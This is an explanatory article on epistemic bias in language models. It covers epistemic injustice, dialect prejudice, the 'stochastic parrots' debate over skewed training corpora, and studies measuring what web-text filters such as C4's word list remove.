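# Epistemic Bias in Language Models: Which Viewpoints and Dialects They Favour, and How It Is Measured

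## What epistemic bias is

Epistemic bias is a systematic skew or gap in the knowledge, viewpoints or ways of speaking that a language model represents. A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large amount of text, to continue a passage with likely words; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each run on one. The skew often shows only when people make the same request many times. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) repeatedly asked models to write about a famous physicist. The models named about 6% of the people on Wikipedia's list of physicists, most often Einstein. An essay on Einstein can be accurate and satisfy someone who asks once, but it becomes a problem when a whole class asks and every student hands in an essay on him.

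The term "epistemic bias" is new and its scope is not settled. San Martín (2025), in *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work*, writes for terminologists, who compile approved terms and definitions for specialised fields, and uses the term for distortions in how models represent and organise knowledge. These distortions come from whatever knowledge is most common in a model's training text. San Martín compares the result to a prototype in psychology, the example people treat as most typical of a category, such as a robin for birds. Human prototypes change with context, so in a lesson on radioactivity the typical physicist is probably Marie Curie. A model instead leans toward one range of knowledge, which San Martín identifies as dominant scientific paradigms, institutions of the Global North, well-documented fields and prevailing schools of thought. Research from the Global South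 and emerging fields is obscured. San Martín bases this argument on how models work rather than on measurements, but it suggests what later studies could measure.

San Martín lists linguistic, temporal, cultural and social bias as separate kinds but acknowledges that they overlap in practice. For example, a technical term that exists only in Austrian German is both a way of speaking and a piece of knowledge. It therefore makes sense to count a linguistic or cultural bias as epistemic whenever it changes what a reader can learn.

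In *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, an information-systems conference paper, Van Slyke, Sarabadani and Mosafer (2025) call epistemic bias "largely overlooked". That is fair of the term but less fair of the bias itself, because researchers had been measuring parts of it for years under other names, in work such as opinion surveys of models and tests of dialect prejudice.

### Error, stereotype and statistical bias

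A checker can find a factual error by comparing a single answer with a reliable reference. Such checks can miss narrowness, because each answer can be accurate even if the answers together cover a narrow range of views. The two problems can overlap, since a model is likely both to leave things out and to get things wrong on topics with little training text.

Stereotyping is a form of what San Martín and many others call social bias, meaning prejudiced views and discriminatory attitudes toward groups defined by traits such as gender, race and age. A model can treat groups evenly and still present a narrow range of knowledge. Kirsten and colleagues illustrate this with an abstract case in which three groups each hold different pieces of knowledge and a system presents one piece from each. The system represents the groups equally but omits most of what they know. Conversely, a model can offer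 a wide range of explanations on a topic where no group's standing is at issue.

Statistical bias is a narrower idea. It is the difference between the average value of an estimate and the true value, written E[θ̂] − θ, where θ̂ is the estimate and θ the true value. The result depends on what is chosen as θ. Suppose that 40% of the passages about physicists in a model's training text concern Einstein, and that the model names Einstein in 40% of its answers. If θ is Einstein's share of those passages, the bias is zero. If θ is his share of a list of hundreds of physicists, which is less than 1%, the bias is more than 39 percentage points.

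Epistemic bias is sometimes confused with an older term, "epistemological bias". Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky (2013), in *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language*, studied edits that Wikipedia's volunteers had made to bring articles into line with the site's neutrality policy. They sorted the bias into two classes. Framing bias comes from loaded words, such as "McMansions" for large houses. Epistemological bias comes from wording that implies a judgement about whether a claim is true. For example, "realized" presupposes that the claim is true, and "claimed" casts doubt on it where "stated" does not. In a sample of 100 edits, 43 dealt with epistemological bias. *The Media Bias Taxonomy* (2023) still lists the term in this sense, as a form of linguistic bias. Andrews and Chiazor (2024), in *Epistemic Bias as a Means for the Automated Detection of Injustices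 in Text*, use "epistemic bias" in work on software that looks for implicit injustices in writing. Bias of this sort is a property of a sentence, and an editor can fix it by changing a word, whereas no rewording would fix the physicist case.

### Epistemic injustice

Much of the writing on the subject takes its moral terms from the British philosopher Miranda Fricker. In her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*, Fricker distinguishes two ways of wronging people in their capacity as knowers.

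Testimonial injustice happens when a hearer's prejudice about a speaker leads the hearer to give that person too little credibility. Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, use the water crisis in Flint, Michigan as an example. After the city began drawing water from the polluted Flint River, residents reported that it was discoloured and smelled of sewage. Officials repeatedly dismissed them until academic researchers found alarming levels of lead. The example is slightly looser than Fricker's definition, which requires prejudice against an identity, because the officials were also motivated to protect their reputations, as Kay and colleagues mention.

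Hermeneutical injustice ("hermeneutical" means to do with interpretation) happens when a society lacks the concepts someone needs to understand an experience or explain it to others. Fricker's example is sexual harassment. Before the phrase came into use in the 1970s, women who had experienced it often had no name for it, because men dominated the professions that shape public language.

Both ideas have drawn criticism. The philosopher Rebecca Mason objects that the people affected may have good concepts of their own that dominant groups ignore. This matters for language models because a model can seldom produce the words for an experience even when its training text contains them. Other critics say that Fricker, whose theory concerns who gets credit as a knower, overlooked Black feminist scholars who had explored similar ideas earlier.

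Epistemic bias describes a model's output relative to some reference, while epistemic injustice is a moral judgment that someone has been wronged. A model that names only Einstein when asked for a scientist is biased, but it is hard to say whom it has wronged. A model that rates a job applicant lower because of the applicant's dialect is biased and also wrongs the applicant.

### From people to models

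In Fricker's cases, both the speaker and the hearer are people. Kay and colleagues put a generative model between them and describe four forms of injustice that can result. In "amplified" testimonial injustice, a model repeats a discrediting story from its training text to a huge audience. This extends Fricker's account, because the audience must give the machine too much credibility as well as giving the victim too little. The evidence is a pair of tests from early 2023 in which NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked for texts promoting 100 known false narratives. GPT-3.5 complied with 80 of the requests and GPT-4 with all 100, including one for the story that grieving families of the Parkland school shooting were actors. Because the testers had asked for falsehoods, the tests measured compliance, not what an ordinary user would have encountered, and both models are now outdated.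 In the "manipulative" form, people deliberately produce such material, as when a guide to making racist images with Microsoft's Bing Image Creator circulated on the forum 4chan.

The other two forms extend hermeneutical injustice. "Generative hermeneutical ignorance" is a model's lack of the cultural background needed to portray a group properly. The evidence for it is slight, consisting of a blogger's remarks on a slideshow in which the image generator Midjourney had given Native Americans and Japanese feudal warriors the wide grin of an American group photograph. "Access injustice" arises when what people can learn from a system depends on who they are. Kay and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-3.5 gave lower average death tolls for an airstrike when asked in Turkish than when asked in Kurmanji, the northern Kurdish language. Of the four examples, this one comes closest to epistemic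 bias as researchers now measure it, because the same question gets different information depending on the language. It also involves error, since at least one of the tolls must be wrong. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) reports a related notion from Helm and colleagues called "language modeling bias", in which systems are precise in the languages of dominant groups but much weaker on concepts that matter to marginalised communities.

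In *Knowledge-Enhanced Language Models Are Not Bias-Proof*, Kraft and Soulier (2024) trace the injustice back to how reference works are written. Engineers often try to make models more accurate by feeding them facts from Wikipedia or its database counterpart, Wikidata. Kraft and Soulier argue that neither source is neutral. According to a 2023 community report, women were 13% of active editors on the projects of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs both. Other editors are more likely to undo women's contributions, particularly early on, and some women and LGBTQIA+ editors have received death threats. Kraft and Soulier interpret this as testimonial injustice that turns into hermeneutical injustice: editors reject some people's contributions, which leaves gaps in the reference work, and those gaps carry over into models that use it.

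Kraft and Soulier tested the last step on RoBERTa, a small model by today's standards, and on KEPLER and CoLAKE, two versions of it with added Wikidata knowledge. On one test of stereotypes, all three preferred the stereotyped sentence about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. On fill-in-the-blank facts about people ("Dante was born in ___"), plain RoBERTa got 12.7% right for women and 19.4% for men, while CoLAKE got 13.8% and 21.0%. The added facts slightly improved accuracy for both and left the gap about the same. Kraft and Soulier call the analysis preliminary and acknowledge that the models are few and old, but the results undercut the assumption that more facts automatically mean less bias.

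### How developers build a model

Developers build a model in stages, and a skew can enter or grow at each one. They start with a corpus, a huge body of text mostly from the web. Its largest source is probably Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. San Martín reports that a 2025 release was 42% English, with Russian next at 6.5%.

A pretraining filter, which may be a simple word list or a trained classifier, then removes documents the developers do not want. Next-word training, or pretraining, runs the remaining text through the model and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gives a high probability to the word that actually comes next. In preference tuning, the next stage, people rate or compare the model's answers. A second model, the reward model, is often trained to predict their ratings, and further training pushes the first model toward answers that score well. Finally,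 a separate model called the guardrail checks prompts and answers while the system is in use and labels some of them unsafe.

Any of these stages could help explain why a model names Einstein. Web pages mention him more than other physicists, training rewards likely continuations, and raters may well prefer a name they recognise. The answer alone doesn't show which stage contributed most.

### Dialects and standard varieties

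A dialect is a variety of a language that a region or a social group shares, with its own vocabulary, pronunciation and grammar. By this definition everyone speaks a dialect, including people who speak Standard American English (SAE), the variety that schools teach and most publishers print. SAE has its status because those schools and publishers use it, not because it is more logical than other dialects.

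Linguists do not treat non-standard dialects as faulty speech, because these dialects have their own rules, which speakers can break. Most research on models has examined African American English (AAE), which some papers call AAVE or AAL. In AAE, "she be working" means that she works regularly, and "she working" means that she is working now. Saying "she be working right now" about a single occasion is a mistake in AAE, much as "she work now" is in Standard American English (SAE). English teachers correct double negatives, but they are standard grammar in Spanish, where "no vino nadie" (literally "didn't come nobody") is correct Spanish for "nobody came".

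If a language model treats "she be working" as a mistake for "she is working", it loses the information that the work is habitual. If it takes the dialect as a sign of a less capable or less reliable speaker, it reproduces the pattern of Fricker's testimonial injustice, with the model in place of the human hearer. The problem also affects standard varieties. Austrian German has its own standard vocabulary, but when a researcher cited by San Martín asked three models for Austrian terms, some of the terms they gave were from Germany.

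### Skewed compared with what?

Every measurement of epistemic bias has to specify a point of comparison, because something can only be skewed relative to something else. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) makes this explicit by recasting several of the injustices philosophers describe as shortfalls between an ideal state and the actual one. Someone must define the ideal before the shortfall can be measured.

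The choice of reference changes the result. Kraft and Soulier found that women make up about 20% of the people in Wikidata, which is about 30 percentage points below their share of the world's population. The gap would probably be smaller if the reference were the people covered in newspapers and reference books, because those sources also left women out. Similarly, a model's share of AAE could look low compared with the number of people who speak it but normal compared with the amount of it in print. It is also disputed whether any reference is neutral. In the physicist case, Kirsten and colleagues used Wikipedia's list as the reference, and they warn that such lists are incomplete and may be biased. A model could score 100% by naming every physicist on the list and still miss everyone Wikipedia's editors had left out.

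## The "stochastic parrots" argument about training corpora

The best-known argument about skewed training text comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 conference paper in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues asked whether language models could be too big. Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington. Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics research team with Margaret Mitchell, who signed the paper "Shmargaret Shmitchell". The fourth author was Angelina McMillan-Major. "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and the title compares a model to a parrot that strings together phrases it has heard.

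Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. Gebru left in December 2020. Google said she resigned, but she said Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, said the work "didn't meet our bar" and "ignored too much relevant research", according to the blog post *Navigating the High Seas of AI*.

In the fourth section of the "stochastic parrots" paper, on training data, Bender and colleagues argue that large web corpora overrepresent the "hegemonic" viewpoint, meaning the outlook of socially dominant groups. They add that collecting more text in the same way does not help. Much of the later debate has been about the parrot metaphor rather than this argument.

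### Who ends up in the corpus

Bender and colleagues argue that even a collection as large as Common Crawl does not necessarily reflect how all sorts of people see the world. They say that people and their writing are left out at several stages before training, and that dominant groups lose the least at each stage.

Some people never get online, or never write on the sites that developers use. The web overrepresents the young and people in rich countries, and popular sources are narrower still. OpenAI built the corpus for GPT-2, its 2019 model, from pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, 67% of Reddit's US users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29, an age group that makes up about a fifth of American adults. In surveys of Wikipedia's contributors, 8.8 to 15% were women or girls. Kraft and Soulier report 13% for 2023, so the gap does not seem to have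 closed.

These survey figures are the firmest part of the argument, but they count people, not text or opinions. The Reddit figure is also less directly related to the corpus than it seems, because Reddit's users selected GPT-2's training text but other people wrote most of it. When a young man on Reddit links to a newspaper article, for example, the journalist's words enter the corpus.

Other people get online and then leave. Bender and colleagues cite an ethnography of Twitter by Jones, who documented cases in which people who received death threats lost their accounts while the senders kept theirs. Jones found harassment of many overlapping groups, including domestic abuse victims, trans people, immigrants and disabled people. Bender and colleagues infer a feedback loop in which those who stay shape the site to suit themselves, which makes it less welcoming to everyone else. An ethnography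 is good evidence that this happens, but not of how often. Nobody can count the posts that people decided not to write, though a survey could at least have asked people how much less they posted.

People who leave the big sites may write elsewhere, where a crawler can miss them. A crawler collects pages by following links, so it is less likely to find a page that few others link to. The paper's example is a community of older bloggers in the US and UK who write about age discrimination. The inference follows from how crawlers work, but Bender and colleagues give no count to support it. They could probably have checked how many of the blogs were in Common Crawl, which is public, but GPT-3's final corpus was not open to anyone outside OpenAI.

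Developers then filter the crawled pages. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to pick out the Common Crawl pages most similar to a reference set of Reddit-linked pages, Wikipedia and books. The Reddit and Wikipedia surveys are therefore relevant to the rest of the web too, because the tastes of those two communities helped decide which other pages were kept. Bender and colleagues say that nobody had measured what else the classifier removed.

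Google filtered its Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus more crudely, by discarding every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words. Most of the words are sexual, and a few are racial slurs or terms linked to white supremacy. The list includes "twink", a slang word for a slim young gay man, so the filter removes pages where gay men use the word about themselves as well as pornography. Bender and colleagues conclude that the list "undoubtedly" weakens the influence of online spaces built by and for LGBTQ people. The list is public, so the direction of the effect is hard to dispute. The size of the effect was unknown in 2021, though later audits have counted some of what such filters remove.

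### Why more text does not help

A little arithmetic shows why size makes no difference to this argument. Let N be the number of people in a group, and let a, s, c and f be the fractions of their potential writing that survive unequal access, harassment, crawling and filtering. The group's text in the corpus is then proportional to

N × a × s × c × f.

If two groups are the same size, but the second group's fraction is 80% of the first's at each of the four steps, the second group ends up with about 41% (0.8⁴) as much text as the first. It makes up half of the combined population but produces about 29% of the combined text. If the developer crawls ten times as many pages in the same way, both groups' text grows tenfold and the second group's share stays at about 29%.

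The 80% is invented, and Bender and colleagues give no such rate for any step. Their conclusion depends on the losses running mostly in one direction, because a step that favoured the second group could cancel a step that hurt it. They say every step favours the dominant view. The word list gives some reason to doubt that, since it includes "swastika" and "white power" and so presumably removes many white supremacist pages, along with pages that criticise white supremacists.

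The section's boldest claim is that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in English training text than in the general population. The surveys cannot establish this, because they show that young men are overrepresented on Reddit but not what share of the linked pages is misogynistic. A test would need to compare the proportion of text that expresses each view with the proportion of people who hold it, and to account for the fact that one person may write a thousand posts and another none. The nearest evidence in the paper is a study by Gehman and colleagues, who found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from banned Reddit forums in GPT-2's training data. The study shows that such material was present, but the comparison with the general population, which may well be correct, was still an inference in 2021.

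### Value-lock

Social movements often try to change how people talk, and a model trained before the change has learned the old usage. Bender and colleagues use the term "value-lock" for the danger that technology relying on a language model will keep older, less inclusive understandings in use. To take Fricker's example, a model trained only on text from the 1960s could not have offered the phrase "sexual harassment" to a woman who needed it.

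The paper's example is Black Lives Matter. As the movement grew, Wikipedia's coverage of shootings of Black people increased, and articles appeared sooner after the event. Editors also went back to earlier shootings and connected them with new ones. A model trained on an older copy of Wikipedia would have learned a less complete account of the same history.

Bender and colleagues gave two reasons to expect a lock. One was that even large companies probably could not afford to retrain models often enough to keep up. This reason now looks weak, because the leading developers release new models several times a year. Their chatbots can also search the web for things that happened after training ended, so an answer can include a phrase coined last week.

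Even a recently trained model may still reflect older framings. If 95 of every 100 passages on a subject use an older framing and 5 use a newer one, a developer who retrains tomorrow still has the same mix of text, because the old passages remain. Bender and colleagues anticipated something like this when they warned that new framings could get lost in "the big-ness of data". Search helps only if the query brings up pages that use the newer framing, and a user who does not know the new term is unlikely to type it.

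"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argues that training data can misrepresent social movements because news organisations cover some of them badly or not at all. They often ignore peaceful protests and report the violent ones, usually critically. Neither retraining a model nor giving it search fixes this, because both depend on what someone has published.

The lock in its strict form, a model stuck at a certain date, has mostly disappeared from the big commercial chatbots. It can persist where a company builds a product on an old model and leaves it running. Elsewhere it looks more like a lag, which researchers could measure by taking terms whose preferred form changed at a known time and checking how soon successive models adopted the new form.

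### Documentation debt

Developers who don't know what a corpus contains will be unable to look for what is missing. Bender and colleagues call it "documentation debt" when a dataset is undocumented and too large to document afterwards. Without documentation, people harmed by the model have little evidence to support a complaint. Bender and colleagues propose budgeting for documentation at the start and collecting only as much text as that budget covers.

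Training corpora were growing very fast. By the paper's figures, Google trained its 2019 model BERT on 16 gigabytes of text, and a year later OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 570 gigabytes. Assuming about six bytes per English word and 250 words a minute, one person reading day and night would take about 20 years to finish BERT's corpus and about 700 to finish GPT-3's.

Bender and colleagues want records of how developers collected the text, why they chose it, and who might suffer from the model's mistakes. Nobody expects a documenter to read every word, and much of this work takes no longer for a large corpus than for a small one. "All pages that Reddit users linked to" describes millions of documents in one line, although it gives no idea of what they contain. The paper does not specify how much detail counts as documentation, so it is unclear how tightly the proposal would limit corpus size. The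 largest developers have in any case kept adding text.

Bender and colleagues recommend that developers curate training data as well as document it, choosing what to include instead of taking everything and removing the worst. They want developers to seek out communities that are underrepresented on the web, much as some teachers have turned to oral history because colonial views dominate the written record.

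### Is the problem size?

The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2021), in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, agreed with most of the paper and called its fourth section "an important read". Goldberg objected to the title because small models can also learn from bad text, and can be just as racist, sexist and hard to interpret as large ones. Goldberg worried that people who had heard about the dangers of large models would conclude that small ones were safe.

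Gebru replied on social media that "size" was meant to include the size of the training data. Goldberg answered that this did not justify the title, because the paper shows that a large corpus does not guarantee diversity, not that a corpus can be too large. If someone managed to collect a great deal of high-quality text, Goldberg saw no reason to expect it to be worse than a small amount.

Goldberg is right about the chain from internet users to corpus. Size cancels out of the arithmetic, so a small corpus from the same sources would have the same 29%. Size does matter for documentation, because a larger corpus takes more work to check, and "too big" can sensibly mean bigger than anyone has the money to check. Goldberg treats this as a practical challenge, but it is also a limit for a developer with a fixed budget.

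A reader who signed as Mark made a similar point about the models themselves in a comment under Goldberg's text. A simple kind of model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) can be very hard to interpret, while a language model with only 100, if one could exist, would presumably be easy to understand. Large models also need expensive hardware, which keeps some researchers from studying them. Later tests of dialect prejudice found that bias can change as models grow. For these reasons, Goldberg's claim that "size has nothing to do with it" goes too far.

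### Language as people use it

Goldberg's second objection is about what a language model is for. Developers could want a model to reflect its training text as it is, or to reflect the world as they think it should be. Goldberg read the paper as insisting on the second without admitting that this was a political choice, and thought the politics were North American and left-leaning.

A model that keeps the biases in its training text has good uses. A classifier that has never seen a slur will let abusive posts through. Historians and sociologists may want a model of the prejudices that a past society wrote down, and a novelist may want a character who swears. Where such language would do harm, Goldberg would rather have developers deal with it in the application than in the underlying model.

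Several readers replied that the paper does not prescribe what a model may output. Mark pointed out that its section on harms uses many conditionals, such as what follows if a model produces abusive language and someone publishes it. Another reader noted that earlier work by the same authors had raised many of Goldberg's objections. After discussing the point with Gebru and others on Twitter, Goldberg added a note the day after publishing the critique, accepting that the section could be read as advice to careful users, though this had not been the natural reading.

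The section on training text is also hard to reconcile with Goldberg's reading. Bender and colleagues object there to a filter that removes pages containing bad words, partly because it removes pages on which people reclaim slurs. Someone who wanted a model with no slurs in it would be unlikely to make that objection. They prescribe a way of choosing text, in which developers look for underrepresented writers and record what they have done.

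The more damaging reply concerns the phrase "language as it is actually used". Mark cited Bender's remark on Twitter that web text is not a natural sample of language use. Web text leaves out nearly all conversation, and one person who posts all day counts for more than thousands who never post. A reader called MadamePratolungo accused Goldberg of sliding from "the data" to "the world", treating the part of the internet that developers can scrape as a neutral picture of reality. The reader's example was GPT-3's association of Muslims with violence. The great majority of the world's roughly two billion Muslims are peaceful, and the reader asked what use, outside some specialised research, could justify a text generator that misinforms people about them.

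Goldberg answered that the wording was deliberate. Text from Reddit reflects how people write on Reddit, and a model can accurately reflect that text without accurately reflecting anything else. Goldberg also conceded that current models probably fail even at this, because they tend to overrepresent what is common in their training text and underrepresent what is rare.

By this point, Goldberg was comparing a model with its own corpus, while the critics were comparing it with people at large. Goldberg's standard suits a historian studying a body of text, but it suits a general chatbot much less well, because most people who ask a chatbot about Islam are not asking how Reddit users discuss it.

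### One-sidedness and the cost of curation

The harshest early critic was Michael Lissack, a philosopher of science, whose *The Slodderwetenschap (Sloppy Science) of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) responded to a draft from December 2020. Lissack thought the topic important and agreed that the public can easily mistake fluent text for coherent thought. He also disclosed that he had publicly defended Gebru's departure from Google. He argued that the draft presented advocacy as research because it was not labelled as a position paper, left its assumptions unstated, and listed harms without weighing them against benefits.

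Lissack listed twelve assumptions that he thought the argument needed. These include the assumptions that an action is fair only if it also benefits the worst-off, that the dominance of English is a problem, and that some people are wise enough to curate text for everyone else. The list is Lissack's reconstruction, and parts of it are overstated. In one entry, he attributes to Bender and colleagues the belief that methods nobody can explain are inferior "under ALL circumstances", which the published paper does not say. He also compares the draft to the work of Diederik Stapel, a psychologist who invented data. Leaving out the other side of an argument is a fault, but it is nothing like inventing data, and readers can look up the studies that Bender and colleagues cite.

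The complaint about benefits is fairer, although the published version partly addresses it. Bender and colleagues discuss automatic captions for Deaf and hard-of-hearing people, which better language models have improved, and ask how to keep such benefits while reducing the harms.

A reader responding to a similar complaint in Goldberg's text called it a diversion, arguing that much research on language models assumes that bigger is better and nobody asks its authors to label that as a viewpoint. This is a reasonable point about double standards, but whether a label is needed also depends on the claim. Whether 67% of Reddit's US users were men is a factual question, regardless of the politics of the person citing the figure. The claim that the dominance of one outlook wrongs other people is a moral judgement, and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" could easily have said so. It comes close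 when it describes building definitions of acceptable speech into software as "necessarily political".

Lissack is more persuasive on the possible drawbacks of curation. He built a search tool on curated material and says it works well when the uses are known in advance, but handles the unexpected badly and makes chance discoveries less likely. He also asks who will choose the curators and what would stop them from forbidding ideas they dislike.

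Roman Werpachowski, commenting under Goldberg's text in October 2021, pointed out that small datasets can miss small groups altogether. A well-known German credit dataset has 1,000 entries, while Germany has about 60,000 Sorbs, a Slavic minority. A random sample of 1,000 residents would contain, on average, fewer than one. A larger corpus contains more text from a small group even though the group's share stays the same, and a model may need a certain amount to learn anything about the group. Public health researchers deliberately oversample small groups for this reason, which is a form of curation. Werpachowski also warned that curators have their own biases. For example, someone who thinks Reddit is trash will take very little from it.

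Bender's answer is that someone chooses the data in any case. In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, a lecture given in February, Bender (2026) said that people treat datasets as representative because they are large or uncurated, even though their makers have decided where to collect data, how to filter it and what labels to apply. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an uncurated corpus is neutral, but a weaker one to Werpachowski, who accepts that large models have problems and doubts only that curated ones would be free of them.

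### The separate claim about understanding

The "parrot" in the title refers to a separate argument about whether language models can learn meaning. In 2020 Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller argued that language pairs form with meaning, and that a model trained only on form has no way to learn the meaning. The 2021 paper builds on this, describing a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" whose output is not grounded in an intention to communicate or in any model of the world.

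Results from the past few years have weakened this claim. Researchers trained a small model only on moves from the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. When they altered the representation, the model's predicted moves changed to match. In May 2026, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points in a plane that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. "Haphazardly" is a poor description of how a model produces such a proof. One could still argue that the model did not intend to communicate anything, since a correct proof does not settle questions about intent.

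The argument about corpora does not depend on whether models understand language. Someone who understood every word in a library stocked by one political party would still know little about the other. A model trained on text that few women wrote could prove new theorems, and the proofs would not reveal that gap in its training data. A model with no understanding could also reproduce a wide range of views if its training text contained them.

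The paper's account of harm connects the two arguments. Bender and colleagues think that a skew does more damage when readers mistake fluent text for the considered words of an accountable person. A more capable model might also make up for a gap in its text, for example by searching for other sources when all of its own come from one country. Surveys of Reddit users can't show whether models do this, so researchers would have to examine the models' answers.

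Some of the paper's critics make the same distinction. Gyges, in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, writes that the paper should have been at least two, one raising many valid concerns about ethics and the other making a claim about meaning that is irrelevant or completely wrong. The LessWrong post *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* similarly says that many of the paper's points were defensible, but complains that people keep using the slogan in debates after others have refuted the specific claims behind it.

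More sympathetic readers also separate the claims. In *🎯🦜*, a close reading of the parrot passage, Salvaggio (2026) treats bias as "a different kind of claim" from the one about models of the world, because bias comes from the training corpus. On this reading, a model reflects how people write, including what they leave out, and looking up a live train timetable only gives it more text to respond to. Salvaggio finds it harder to accept the claim that generated text reflects no model of the reader, because companies now use preference tuning to fit a model's answers to a reader they have in mind.

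Gebru was still making the corpus argument in August 2026. In the Democracy Now! interview *Deep Unlearning* (2026), she said that the internet "represents hegemonic views" and described Wikipedia as "overwhelmingly Western and male". The surveys of contributors support "male", but "Western" needs different evidence, such as where the editors live and which places they write about.

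## What filters and guardrails remove

Bender and colleagues warned in 2021 that filtering weakens the influence of marginalised groups, but they had only a list of banned words and no count of the pages it removed. Researchers have since run filters over millions of web pages and compared the pages that were kept with those that were removed. Some filters remove one group's text several times as often as another's, while others show only small differences. The size of the gap also depends on how the researchers assigned text to groups.

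### How the filters work

The simplest filter is a word list, which removes any page that contains a listed word, whatever the context. The list Google used for its Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) began as a way to keep rude words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, where blocking a harmless word does little harm. It includes "sex", so it can remove a page about same-sex marriage or sex education. Some developers apply the same idea to web addresses. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a blocklist of 4.6 million domains and a score for each address based on the words in it.

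To build a toxicity classifier, developers collect comments that people have labelled as toxic or acceptable and train a program to predict the labels. The program scores new text between 0 and 1, and the developers discard text above a threshold such as 0.8. If abusive comments in the training set often contain the word "gay", the program may give a friendly sentence a high score because it contains that word. The labels also depend on who did the labelling. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. Its scores matched the attitudes of raters who were conservative white women, and these raters tended to see African American dialects as more toxic.

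A "quality" classifier learns from two piles of text. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the one that OpenAI had used for GPT-3. One pile held Wikipedia articles, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the other held random pages from Common Crawl. The program gives each word or short phrase a weight, choosing the weights that best separate the piles, and then scores a new page as

P(high quality) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)),

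where x₁ measures how often the first phrase appears on the page, w₁ is its weight and b is a constant. Nobody labels any page as good or bad. A phrase tends to get a positive weight if it is more common in the first pile than in the second, so an accurate, well-written page can score low because its style or subject is rare in Wikipedia, books and Reddit links.

### What the C4 word list removed

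Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without the word list. The list had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages. When they sorted a sample of 100,000 removed pages by topic, only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics. Among the identity terms they checked, those for sexual orientations were the most likely to appear on removed pages. In a small sample they read, 22% of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. The list therefore did part of what Google intended, but it also removed many harmless pages.

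Dodge and colleagues measured dialect with a classifier that other researchers had built by linking the words in 60 million tweets to the racial makeup of the places the tweets came from. According to this classifier, the word list removed 42% of pages in African American English (AAE) and 32% of pages in "Hispanic-aligned" English, but only 6.2% of pages in "White-aligned" English. In the finished corpus, 97.8% of pages were White-aligned and 0.07% were AAE.

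The 42% depends on a classifier that often labels pages as AAE when they show no features of it. For *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), three native speakers of AAE with a background in linguistics read 1,054 pages from C4 that the same classifier had labelled as AAE. They found features of AAE on 45% of the pages to which the classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but on only 23% of those it scored above 0.9. Many of the pages were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. In the version of C4 made without the word list, nearly 15% of the AAE-labelled pages shared phrases with hip hop lyrics, which often contain words on the list. The 42% therefore describes pages whose vocabulary resembles tweets from Black neighbourhoods, and the rate for AAE itself could be higher or lower.

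Grammar gives some independent support. Deas and colleagues ran a second program that looks for 17 grammatical features of AAE, and all of them were less frequent after the word list was applied. The most common feature in the unfiltered version, the missing "is" in sentences like "she working", became much rarer.

The word list also removed pages that the readers considered stereotyped or unsuitable for a model to produce, but the readers still judged about a quarter of the AAE pages left in C4 to be stereotyped. They agreed about stereotypes no more often than they would by chance, so it is hard to say how much the list helped.

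### How much AAE is left

Deas and colleagues also measured the share of AAE documents in 12 open corpora, which ranged from 70 per million in RedPajama to 1,800 per million in RedPajama-v2. They used a further corpus, FineWeb-Edu, as a baseline because its makers had kept only highly educational pages. It had about 9 AAE documents per million. FineWeb, the larger corpus it came from, had about 300, so selecting for educational value cut the share roughly thirtyfold. Some of the AAE documents removed were probably lyrics and lists of artists that the classifier had mislabelled.

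Filtering only partly explains these low shares. AAE is largely spoken, and transcripts of everyday conversation are scarce online. When Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters on AAE from different sources, 11 scored conversation transcripts above both tweets and lyrics. A developer who wanted more natural AAE would therefore probably gain more from finding such transcripts than from loosening a filter.

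### What counts as quality

Gururangan and colleagues ran their copy of the GPT-3 filter on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools and matched the schools with census data. Schools in richer, more urban and better-educated places scored higher, but each factor had a small effect. Doubling the median home value in a ZIP code was associated with a one-percentage-point increase in a school's average score. Their coefficients imply that a school in a fully urban county with $800,000 homes and degrees held by 60% of adults would score about 12 points higher than one in a fully rural county with $100,000 homes and degrees held by 20%. Together, the factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

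Topic made a bigger difference. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points above pieces about food, while writing as "I" or addressing the reader as "you" lowered scores by 5 points. The comparison between schools did not control for topic, so some of the gap may come from what students in different places write about. News sites that fact-checkers rate as unreliable scored about as well as reliable ones, so a high score was weak evidence of accuracy. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored below fan fiction.

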